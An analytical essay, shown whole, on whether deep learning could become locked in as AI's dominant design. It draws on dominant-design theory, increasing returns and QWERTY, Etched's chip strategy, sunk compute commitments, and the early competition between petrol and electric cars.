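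If we define the product as a large language model, deep learning will last as long as large language models do, but that doesn't tell us how long either will last. Predicting what the most capable AI will be built on requires a broader product class, systems that do intellectual work, in which another technology could replace deep learning. The cyclical model doesn't predict when that would happen. The DC-3's basic pattern lasted about two decades and the tungsten bulb's more than four, but a handful of such cases isn't enough to make a forecast for AI.

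### Can a theory of assembled goods cover AI?

Several researchers would say that the theory of dominant designs can't be applied to deep learning. According to Murmann and Frenken, Suarez and Utterback appear to restrict the theory to complex assembled products, and others limit it to mass markets in which buyers want much the same thing. Anderson and Tushman apply it to any technology free of patent interference, and their evidence includes cement, which is not an assembled product.

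In Utterback's account, a product becomes hard to change because the factory is built around it. Ford had organised its plants so closely around the Model T that it had to shut them down for months in 1927 to change models. An AI company trains a model once and can then copy it for almost nothing, and its equivalent of a factory is a data centre full of GPUs. The same data centre can train a transformer one month and a state-space model the next. Data centres are therefore only a weak obstacle to switching between kinds of neural network, though they would be a stronger one to adopting a successor that ran badly on GPUs.

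The shift from product to process innovation is also hard to find. AI companies work hard to reduce the cost of running their models, as Meta did with Llama 3, but they are still changing the models themselves. This looks more like Utterback's transitional phase than his specific phase.

In *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferràs-Hernández and colleagues (2023) combine theories from economics and management and conclude that AI's dominant design will depend on business models as much as on technology. They expect the leading business model to include AI as a service, in which customers pay to use a system that runs on the supplier's computers.

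That part of the forecast has held up well, since the leading companies now sell their models through subscriptions and paid access. But this does little to protect deep learning from being replaced. AI as a service could remain the dominant design even if the method behind it changed completely, for the reason given in the comparison with mains electricity.

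## Nested design levels and which of them could lock in

A technology can look settled or unsettled depending on how closely one examines it, as the counts of transformers showed. To handle this more systematically, Murmann and Frenken proposed treating a technology as systems nested inside larger systems, and asking at each level which parts most of its functions depend on.

### Systems inside systems

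An aircraft has a fuselage, wings, engines and landing gear. A wing contains flaps, fuel tanks and lights, and a flap has a lattice, a skin and rivets. Murmann and Frenken call this a nested hierarchy. Parts interact mostly within their own subsystem, so engineers can redesign a flap without changing the landing gear. Each level can therefore go through its own cycle of breakthrough, ferment and dominant design. Computer processors, for example, have changed many times while the type of transistor circuit they are built from, CMOS, has stayed the same.

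AI products have nested levels too. A coding assistant consists of a language model and agent software, an ordinary program that gives the model tasks, runs the code it writes and feeds back the results. The model is a stack of similar blocks. In a transformer, each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, both of which work mainly by multiplying and adding numbers.

A settled design at one level can lead to a lot of new activity at the levels below it. After IBM's System/360 became the dominant design for mainframe computers, fewer firms seem to have started making whole computers, but the number of publicly traded firms making computer subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980. So the constant arrival of new AI models and tools doesn't by itself suggest that deep learning is being replaced.

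Murmann and Frenken decide whether two designs are variants or rivals by comparing their operational principles. An operational principle, an idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is the way the parts of a device work together to do its job. In 1809 George Cayley proposed a flying machine with a fixed wing to lift it and a separate source of power to push it forward. Every aeroplane works this way, whether it has propellers or jets. A helicopter works on a different principle because its rotor provides both lift and thrust.

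Deep learning's operational principle is training layered networks by gradient descent. Transformers and state-space models share this principle, as propeller and jet airplanes share theirs. A program made of hand-written logical rules works on a different principle, as a helicopter does from an airplane.

### Why some parts are hard to change

Biologists call the number of traits that a gene affects its pleiotropy. Murmann and Frenken apply the term to a product's components, counting how many of the product's functions would change if engineers changed a given component. Their smallest example has three car parts and two functions.

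| | Engine | Tyres | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Safety | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Functions affected | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In this simplified car, a faster engine is an improvement. New tyres might also make the car faster, but reduce its safety by more than the extra speed is worth.

The more functions a part affects, the less likely a change to it is to improve the design. Suppose each function has a score between 0 and 1, the present design scores 0.8 on all of them, and changing a part gives each function it affects a new score at random. If the part affects one function, a change has a 20% chance of improving the design. If it affects two, the average of the two new scores must exceed 0.8, which has an 8% chance. With six functions, the chance is about 0.4%.

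If the present design scores only 0.5, the chance of improvement is 50% however many functions the part affects. Pleiotropy therefore mainly protects designs that already work well.

Murmann and Frenken call the high-pleiotropy parts core components and the others peripheral. They say a dominant design exists when most products in a class share the same core components. An interface, such as a standard connection between a computer and its accessories, can also be a core component, because changing it would affect everything on both sides.

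Fixing the core of a design makes the remaining search much easier. A reconstruction of the choices facing early glider builders has nine dimensions, including the number of wings, their arrangement and the position of the tail. The nine dimensions allow 12,960,000 different gliders, and settling the first four leaves 6,000.

Engineers sometimes replace core components, but Murmann and Frenken expect the replacement to perform worse at first and to need many other changes before it becomes worthwhile. Something like this happened when Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to images in 2020. It was less accurate than established networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but overtook them when the researchers pretrained it on about 300 million.

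### Four kinds of innovation

Changing a part can affect an industry quite differently from changing how the parts fit together. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes these two changes and uses them to define four kinds of innovation. The AI examples in the table are not from the paper.

| | Parts keep their basic concepts | Parts use new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Connections stay the same** | Incremental: a better-tuned attention layer | Modular: a recurrent layer in place of an attention layer |
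| **Connections change** | Architectural: the original transformer | Radical: a system without layered networks or gradient training |

The transformer belongs under "architectural" because its main parts already existed. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent translation networks since 2014. The 2017 design removed the recurrence and rebuilt the network around attention.

Henderson and Clark were most interested in architectural innovation because it is easy to underestimate. A firm's knowledge of how parts fit together becomes built into its departments and routines, so the firm may recognise every part of a new product and still miss what has changed. Their example was the makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips. The transformer loosely fits their argument, because Google's researchers invented it but OpenAI, then much smaller, did more to turn it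 into a commercial language model. Google may also have held back for other reasons, such as the risk to its reputation.

These labels also depend on the level. Murmann and Frenken point out that a modular innovation at one level can be architectural or radical at the level below. For example, replacing attention with recurrence leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but it is a radical change to a specialist in attention layers.

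The labels also don't measure how much performance improves. OpenAI's GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2, so its design was an incremental innovation, but it could do many things that GPT-2 could not.

### A matrix for an AI system

The matrix below applies the same method to a present-day AI system. It is the author's illustration, based on judgment rather than measurements. A tick means that a function would probably change a lot if a developer replaced the part with a different kind, left the other parts alone and rebuilt the system on the same budget. Cost and speed are per token of output. Tensor software means programs such as PyTorch, in which researchers describe a network as operations on large arrays of numbers.

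| Part | Language | Vision | Coding | Cost | Speed | Long inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication hardware | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Tensor software | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Transformer block | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Gradient training | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | 4 |
| Training objective and data | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning stage | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
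| Agent software | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | 2 |

Hardware and tensor software affect every function because less efficient computation would allow less training on the same budget, which would make the model worse at everything. Gradient training has only four ticks because the cost and speed of running a finished network don't depend on the method used to set its weights.

If only pleiotropy mattered, the three parts with six ticks would be the most stable. Gradient training and the objective and data would come next, and the reinforcement learning stage and agent software would change most easily.

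The field's history since 2012 supports only some of this ranking. AlexNet's creators trained it on two GPUs sold for video games, and developers still use GPUs or chips that do the same kind of arithmetic. Researchers have moved between several software libraries, including Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch, but all of them do much the same job. At the other end of the ranking, developers made reinforcement learning a standard stage for language models only in the 2020s, and most agent software for them is newer still.

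But the ranking is badly wrong about the transformer block. In 2012 the leading image networks relied on convolution, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. Language researchers then favoured recurrent networks for several years before turning to the transformer. The chip company Etched said in 2024 that image and video generators had still used a convolutional design called a U-Net in 2022, but that the top models in every domain were now transformers. Many developers have since begun mixing attention with other mechanisms.

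The ranking also underrates gradient training. It scores the same as the objective and data, yet developers have kept using it while moving from labelled photographs to web text and then to artificial practice tasks.

The transformer block probably changed so easily because its functions tend to improve together. In the arithmetic above, each function got its own random score, but a block that helps a network learn from text often helps it write code and answer questions too. If all six scores rose and fell together, the chance of improvement would be 20%, the same as for a part with one function. Researchers can also test a new block in a small model with little compute, whereas an aircraft maker learns much less from a small aeroplane.

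Gradient training looks more central if we count links between parts instead of counting functions. Murmann and Frenken mention the design structure matrix, which engineers use in product development to record such links. Replacing gradient training would mean rethinking the tensor software, which computes the slopes, and the objective, which must have a slope. It would also mean rethinking the reinforcement learning stage, which adjusts weights in the same way, and probably the block, which researchers chose partly because it trains well by this method. Replacing attention with a state-space layer mainly requires new low-level software.

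Ranked by links, gradient training comes first, followed by hardware and tensor software, then the transformer block along with the objective and data, then reinforcement learning, and finally agent software. This ranking fits the history much better than the first, but that is weak evidence because the history was already known when the second count was made. Future changes will be a fairer test. If leading developers abandon gradient training before the transformer block, the revised ranking is wrong.

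A part can also be stable without being locked in. Gradient training may have lasted only because nobody has found anything better. Lock-in is more plausible for hardware and tensor software, where companies have spent heavily on equipment and engineers have spent years learning to use it. Murmann and Frenken expect firms that make core components to succeed more, and for longer, than firms that make peripheral ones. Nvidia's long lead in AI chips fits this so far.

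### A chip for transformers only

Chip designers have to choose a level years before they have anything to sell, while software developers can put off the choice. Etched chose the transformer, arguing in its 2024 announcement that GPUs waste most of their area on being programmable. By its calculation, the matrix-multiplication circuits in Nvidia's H100 used about 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or a little over 3%. Etched's chip, Sohu, would have the transformer's pattern of computation built into the silicon, leaving room for many more arithmetic circuits. The company said a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s.

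Sohu, Etched's transformer chip, would not be able to run convolutional or recurrent networks. Etched wrote that if a new architecture replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless". According to *Why You Should Join Etched*, a newsletter article, the chip could still run transformers of different sizes and with different attention mechanisms, but couldn't train them.

Two years later the company was offering systems for a broader range of models. In a press release of 30 June 2026, Etched (2026) said that its systems were designed for "models of all shapes" and were running Mamba, a state-space model, as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. On the company's website that day, *Frontier Inference Clusters* (Etched, 2026) described low-voltage arithmetic circuits and fast shared memory, without naming Mamba or the transformer.

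Etched's press release confirms that its hardware runs Mamba but gives no speed, so Mamba might run much less efficiently on it than a transformer does. The announcements also don't make clear how the new chip relates to Sohu. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that Etched "later pivoted" to supporting a variety of architectures. But Converge Digest's *Etched Emerges from Stealth with $800M Raised for AI Inference Systems* (2026) still calls the chip transformer-specific, even though it lists Mamba among the models.

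Etched has not disclosed how its arithmetic circuits work. Deutscher presumes they speed up matrix multiplication and dot products, in which a chip multiplies two rows of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. If so, Etched has switched from designing its chips around the transformer block to designing them around arithmetic that nearly all neural networks need.

The time it takes to develop a chip may explain the change of plan. Deutscher quotes Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, as saying that the first rack of equipment took three years to deliver. It went to the trading firm Jane Street in the summer of 2026. A chip designer needs a target that will stay the same through years of development and sale, and the transformer block was changing too fast for that. Matrix multiplication has been a safer target. However, one company's decision can't prove that this reasoning applies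 generally, and Etched may simply have wanted more customers.

Even a strong hardware commitment to matrix multiplication would protect only part of deep learning. Etched's chips do inference, which means running already-trained models, so they could run a layered network whose weights came from a different learning method. A program that reasoned mainly by following logical rules would probably gain little from these chips.

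### Naming the level in advance

A sceptic could object that with so many levels, a historian can find continuity in any outcome. If developers drop the transformer, the historian can say that deep learning has lasted. If they drop gradient descent, neural networks have lasted, and if they drop neural networks too, machine learning has. A historian who looks at lower levels can instead find a revolution every few months.

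Etched's investors have described its original bet at two different levels. Hamid (2026), in *Etched*, writes that the founders bet on the transformer in 2022 and that their thesis later "expanded to inference more broadly". Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* describes the bold idea of 2022 as a system built specifically for inference, which would mean the founders never had to change their bet. But Etched wrote in 2024 that it had bet on transformers.

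Murmann and Frenken accept that the choice of level can determine what a study finds. The same artefacts can all count as identical or all count as different, depending on how much detail the description includes. Murmann and Frenken ask researchers to specify the level they are studying, the next finer and coarser levels, and the period over which they measure change. This makes studies easier to compare, but a researcher could still pick the level after seeing the results.

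Forecasters can avoid that by naming the level beforehand. Someone might predict, for instance, that in 2036 the most capable AI systems will still be layered networks trained mainly by gradient descent. The next finer level is the transformer block, and the next coarser one is any program that learns from data. The prediction would still be right if the field switched to state-space models, but not if it replaced gradient descent with another learning rule.

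A forecaster could still cheat by naming a level so broad that the prediction can't fail, such as "AI will run on computers". The best protection is to choose the level that matters for a particular decision. A company buying chips needs to know whether matrix multiplication will last. A safety researcher who studies attention layers needs to know whether attention will last, because they could lose years of work to a change that would hardly affect the chip buyer.

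## Increasing returns and lock-in

If chips and tensor software are hard to change, they might keep deep learning in place even after something better appears. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how a market can get stuck with an inferior technology although every buyer chooses sensibly. The cause is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

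### Arthur's model

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a contest between two new technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each immediately makes a permanent choice. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, the other half value A at 8 and B at 10, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value.

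At first, all buyers follow their own taste. Suppose four of the first five prefer A. The next buyer who prefers B will value B at 10 + 1 = 11 and A at 8 + 4 = 12, and so will choose A, as will everyone after that.

A lead of 3 adopters is enough to lock in a technology. Until then, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one, like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses, and it takes an average of 3 × 3 = 9 adopters for either technology to get 3 ahead. One time in four, the first three adopters all choose the same technology and lock it in. If each adopter added only 0.1, the decisive lead would be 21 and the average wait 441 adopters, so weak increasing returns leave the market open for much longer.

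The outcome soon becomes hard to reverse. A subsidy of just over 1 would win back a buyer who naturally prefers B when A leads by 3, but it would take just over 98 when A leads by 100.

In this version neither technology is better overall. Arthur also described a case in which all buyers are alike and B improves faster than A. Puffert reproduces the numbers in *Path Dependence*, some of which are below.

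| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A, which is worth 10, over B, which is worth 4, and each later buyer has even more reason to do the same. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15. B would have been worth 19 if those buyers had chosen it, but with no adopters it is still worth 4.

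Returns to adoption don't always keep increasing. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off, and that popularity can make a technology's inputs scarcer and more expensive. Both effects could apply to AI. Additional users fund better software and more research, but they also compete for the same chips and electricity.

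### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the metal typebars of his typewriter from jamming. Other inventors soon built typewriters without typebars, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

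Touch typing appeared late in that decade, and people learned it on QWERTY. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard that most offices had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard quite cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn their skill, so the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

August Dvorak had helped to patent a rival layout in 1932. David also repeated a claim that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

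*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a Navy experiment in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute. This was a 75% gain, compared with 28% for 18 typists retrained on QWERTY. But the Navy report measured the two groups differently. For the QWERTY typists, it averaged several tests at the beginning and end, which raised their starting speed and lowered their final speed. The averaging at the beginning alone cut their measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak ran the experiment himself.

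Puffert accepts that retraining typists on Dvorak would probably not be worthwhile. Dvorak's advantage is 2–6% in the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer, and about 10% according to the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. But Puffert also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which was through typing schools that taught only QWERTY. QWERTY may well have won by chance, even if little was lost as a result.

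Experiments also provide some evidence against bad lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites laboratory studies by Hossain and Morgan in which markets did not get stuck with an inferior product. But a laboratory game can't reproduce years of practice on one keyboard, which was the main obstacle to switching in David's account.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on earlier events as well as present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis complain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people use the term for three different claims. The last column applies their distinctions to AI.

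| Degree | What it claims | What it would mean for deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm | Another method would have done no better |
| Second | The outcome is worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time | An abandoned method would have done better with the same investment |
| Third | The outcome is worse, and people could have chosen or could still choose a better one at an acceptable cost | AI companies know of a better method that is worth the cost of switching, but don't switch |

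Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because anyone who spots one can make money by correcting it. Suppose that, in Arthur's second example, a company owned B, nobody promoted A, and values changed only after every ten adoptions. The company could win the first ten buyers by paying them 6 each and the next ten by paying them 3 each, a total of 90. B would then be at least as attractive as A. A hundred buyers would receive goods worth 1,750, compared with 1,450 if they had all chosen A, and the company could charge for some of the difference.

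An AI company that discovered a better method would be in a similar position. It could keep the method private, cover the early losses and sell the finished system. But it would first have to recognise that the method was better, and Puffert notes that the cases cited by believers in path dependence usually involve poor foresight.

Liebowitz and Margolis mainly want to know whether markets fail. Their distinction between second-degree and third-degree path dependence doesn't help forecast how long deep learning will last, because the technology would last just as long under either.

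### The argument for deep learning's lock-in

The case for lock-in can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning's complements, such as chips, trained people and software, are large.
2. They are specific to deep learning.
3. A successor could not reuse them.
4. Therefore a better successor could lose.

The conclusion also requires the cost of switching to exceed the gain. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* argues that people have reason to stay with the old technology unless the present value of the new one's future benefits exceeds the switching cost.

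The first premise is clearly true of chips and data centres. By July 2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within a few months. The workforce is harder to measure, but NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025.

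The second premise is only partly true. Some of the money buys land, buildings, power connections and cooling, which any kind of computer can use. GPUs can also run graphics and scientific simulations, though newer ones devote much of their chip area to the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate.

CUDA, the system Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its GPUs, is often cited as an example of lock-in. Koska (2026), in *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia's CUDA Moat*, says that research teams spent 80% of their engineering hours struggling to manage GPUs, and that moving CUDA code to AMD or Intel chips means rewriting it. Koska founded an AI infrastructure company, so he has an interest in making these claims. He also argues that newer tools, such as OpenAI's Triton, now let the same code run almost equally well on different chips.

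But CUDA ties customers to Nvidia rather than to deep learning. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, so deep learning already runs on a large scale without CUDA. If CUDA's hold weakened, deep learning would probably become cheaper and harder to displace. PyTorch is more specific to deep learning, because one of its main functions is to calculate the gradients for gradient descent.

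Whether the third premise holds depends on the successor. The table compares two possibilities. Its entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Complement | Layered networks with a new learning rule | Programs that reason by logical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | Reusable | Reusable |
| GPUs and similar chips | Mostly reusable | Mostly idle |
| CUDA | Mostly reusable | Some use |
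| PyTorch | Array operations reusable, slope calculations not | Little use |
| Researchers' skills | Mostly reusable | Partly reusable |
| Test questions and tasks | Reusable | Reusable |

The argument is much stronger against unfamiliar kinds of AI than against close relatives of deep learning. But even an unfamiliar successor that can't use GPUs isn't necessarily expensive to adopt. For example, a program of logical rules might run on ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful.

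Existing skills are also a weaker barrier to change in AI than they were in typing. Switching keyboards meant retraining every typist, whereas a new kind of AI would require only its builders to retrain. Many researchers who had used older statistical methods for speech recognition and translation took up neural networks within a few years of AlexNet. A small team could build the first version of a successor while everyone else kept using deep learning.

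Divided ownership can also keep an inferior technology in use. Puffert describes the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. By one estimate, larger wagons and the accompanying changes would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal mines and the railways.

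AI computing capacity has far fewer owners to coordinate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Any of them could fill one data centre with different machines and benefit without waiting for the others to switch.

### The hardware lottery

Lock-in may also work earlier, by preventing a better method from ever showing better results. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is the best.

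Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors were too slow at the huge number of multiplications involved. Then video game players funded the development of GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Other ideas may now be neglected because they don't suit current AI hardware. Capsule networks, an unusual design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

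Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both at Google DeepMind, describe a feedback loop in a 2025 essay for SIGARCH's blog, Computer Architecture Today. Chips are very good at matrix multiplication, so researchers rewrite their problems as matrix multiplications. The resulting methods become dominant, and companies then design chips even more narrowly for them. An idea that didn't rely on matrix multiplication might never be tested fairly.

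The essay also gives the opposing view, that deep learning won on merit. This view draws on the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the methods which gain most from extra computation eventually win. On this view, shared hardware makes the competition fairer, because everyone tests their ideas on the same machines and benefits when those machines improve. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that when everyone uses the same hardware, nobody notices which ideas it has excluded.

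Both views can be partly right, since how much a method gains from extra computation depends on which kind of computation is cheap. But luck with hardware is a poor explanation for the decline of symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules. Symbolic programs had suitable processors and even their own programming languages, LISP and Prolog, decades before neural networks had anything comparable. The lottery is a more serious problem for ideas that need hardware nobody sells, such as networks whose units, somewhat like brain cells, do nothing until a signal arrives.

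Nuclear power may offer a parallel. In Puffert's summary, the economist Robin Cowan argued that the standard light-water reactor began as a submarine power plant, and that governments rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War. Engineers then learned so much about it that it remained the sensible choice, though other designs might have been better with equal development. Such claims are hard to test. David acknowledged in a later reply to critics that judging how much path dependence matters raises difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise.

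Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg recommend making AI chips more general, so that they can run new approaches as they appear. Etched's move away from a transformer-only chip was a small step in this direction.

### Does money already spent protect deep learning?

The money companies have already spent on deep learning shouldn't affect whether they abandon it, because they can't recover that money whichever technology they choose next. As Liebowitz and Margolis explain, a firm will keep using old equipment for as long as running it costs less than the full cost of the new equipment.

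Suppose a data centre spends $1 on electricity, staff and repairs for each unit of AI work, and another $3 on its chips and building. A rival technology then arrives that does the same work for $2, including the cost of its equipment. The old data centre stays open until the rival's cost falls below $1, because its chips and building are already paid for. But nobody builds another one like it, because the full cost would be $4. If the rival can also do valuable work that the old system can't, it may win customers at a much higher price.

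Past spending therefore protects existing plant, and how much this matters depends on how much of the plant is old. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, it will quadruple in 18 months, and three quarters of it will then be less than 18 months old, even if nobody scraps anything. Total capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the share would be about four fifths.

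Most decisions about AI hardware are therefore about new equipment, where past spending doesn't protect the incumbent technology. New generations of chips also arrive quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026, Nvidia's H100, the company's leading AI chip three years earlier, brought in less than 10% of its AI revenue.

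This would change if growth slowed. If capacity doubled only every three years, about 29% of it would be under 18 months old. Companies would then have a lot of old equipment with low running costs and less reason to buy anything new, so a slump in AI investment could make deep learning harder to replace.

Rapid turnover is not always enough to end lock-in, either. Over half of the world's railway routes use a track width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment is still in service, but the width has lasted because new carriages had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing carriages. AI chips have a weaker version of this problem. Chips that train the same model together have to be compatible, but a company can fill its next data centre with a different kind, as Google and Amazon do with their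 own designs.

Long-term contracts are a better objection to the calculation, because they commit money before the plant exists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share-sale filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half the total is due by the end of 2030.

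Some of these commitments are firmer than others. An earlier version of the filing gave a total of $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The company also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

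Once a company has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, using it costs almost nothing extra. The contracts therefore favor deep learning in the same way sunk costs do, even for capacity that hasn't been built yet. If a successor to deep learning needed different chips, Anthropic might have to pay for those as well as the capacity it had already committed to.

But Anthropic's commitment is to computing, and a successor to deep learning that ran well on the same chips could use the capacity Anthropic has already reserved. The contracts don't bind the rest of the market either. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A newcomer with better technology could take them, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the capacity. The contracts would mostly help deep learning indirectly,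 because companies might sell capacity they no longer needed at close to its running cost, and the newcomer would have to compete with that price.

### Will AI make switching cheaper?

The cost of switching technologies, which for keyboards included retraining typists, may be falling in AI because AI systems can now rewrite much of the software that ties an industry to one technology. Genewein and colleagues reported an early example, a 500,000-line translation.

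AI is particularly well suited to moving existing software to a new chip. The old program defines what the new one should do, so the AI can check its work by comparing their outputs. Cheaper code also helps newcomers more than incumbents in one respect, since incumbents have already paid for their software.

Building software for a successor would be harder, as there might be no old program to copy. Developers would have to find out which settings make the new method stable and which faults appear only at large scale. AI can help with those experiments, but running them still takes computing time. AI systems may also write better code for PyTorch than for an unfamiliar kind of system, because they were trained on so much PyTorch code. And companies will use the same AI tools to make deep learning cheaper.

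Hardware would be slower to change than software. Etched needed three years to deliver its first rack, even though it was building for neural networks that already had customers. AI may shorten the design work, but someone still has to make the chips, install them and find the power to run them. A successor to deep learning that runs on GPUs could avoid most of that delay.

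## The petrol engine's dominance and the return of electric cars

Cars are a better test of lock-in than keyboards, because the technology that lost has come back. Petrol cars took over the American market in the first few years of the twentieth century, and petrol and diesel cars then dominated the world's roads for more than a hundred years. Battery-powered cars, which outsold petrol cars in 1900, are now displacing them in China and much of Europe.

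### Three kinds of car

A buyer in 1900 could choose between steam, electric and petrol cars. A steam car burned fuel under a boiler, and the steam drove the engine. An electric car had a motor powered by heavy lead–acid batteries. A petrol car had an internal combustion engine, which burned fuel inside its cylinders. Petrol ranked last of the three in that year's US Census, according to Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*.

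| Type | Cars built in the US, 1900 | Share | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1,681 | 40% | $682 |
| Electric | 1,575 | 38% | $1,822 |
| Petrol | 936 | 22% | $938 |

Many experts expected petrol cars to remain a small part of the market. In *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014), the historian David Kirsch says that leading engineers of the time would probably have predicted electric cars everywhere, with petrol never getting more than 2% of the market. But by September 1902 the trade journal *Motor World* judged that petrol had taken the lead. In 1904 Olds alone built more than 5,000 petrol cars, more than the whole industry's output of steam and electric cars. Europe had settled on petrol even earlier. By one estimate from 1902, at least nine in ten cars on British roads had petrol engines.

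Steam lost mainly because of running costs. The popular American steamers also burned petrol, but less efficiently. In a 1902 US trial, steamers averaged 8.4 miles to the gallon and petrol cars 16.1, and several steamers also used about a gallon of water per mile. On those figures, with petrol at 12 cents a gallon, a petrol car's lower fuel bill made up for its higher price only after about 37,000 miles. In Europe, where petrol cost perhaps twice as much, the break-even distance was about half that. Foreman-Peck argues that the steamer therefore suited a country with cheap oil and cars that didn't go far, and that it lost its advantage as cars became reliable enough to cover more miles.

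### Why petrol beat electricity

The electric car's basic problem was weight. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, while even a modern lead–acid battery stores only about 35. Early engines wasted most of the energy in their fuel, but a petrol car could still carry far more usable energy for its weight. According to Foreman-Peck, electric cars of the late 1890s needed recharging every 16 miles. Rhodes reports that later ones could travel 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads, but then took many hours to charge.

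Electric cars did well on short trips in town, where range mattered less. But the wealthy men who bought most early cars wanted to tour the countryside. Oil companies already sold petrol there through their national network for distributing kerosene and petrol, while small towns had hardly any electricity. Bad roads outside the cities were also hard on cars with heavy batteries.

Petrol had won most of the American market before the Model T or the electric starter appeared, so these two popular explanations can't account for its victory, though they help to explain why electrics never recovered. Ford launched the Model T in 1908 at about $850 and had cut the price to $600 by 1912. Petrol cars originally had to be started with a hand crank, which was exhausting and could injure the driver, and Cadillac began selling cars with an electric starter in 1912. Mom (1997) describes the modern car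 as an "electrified" one, and sees the electric car's failure as a success for the automobile in general. The starter, for example, gave petrol cars one of the electric car's main advantages.

Taalbi (2025), in *On the gendering of the early American electric car*, found that makers first advertised electrics to businessmen and family men, and turned to women only when market share was already falling. A third explanation, that electrics failed because people came to see them as women's cars, therefore also has the order of events wrong, though the new image may have made the decline worse.

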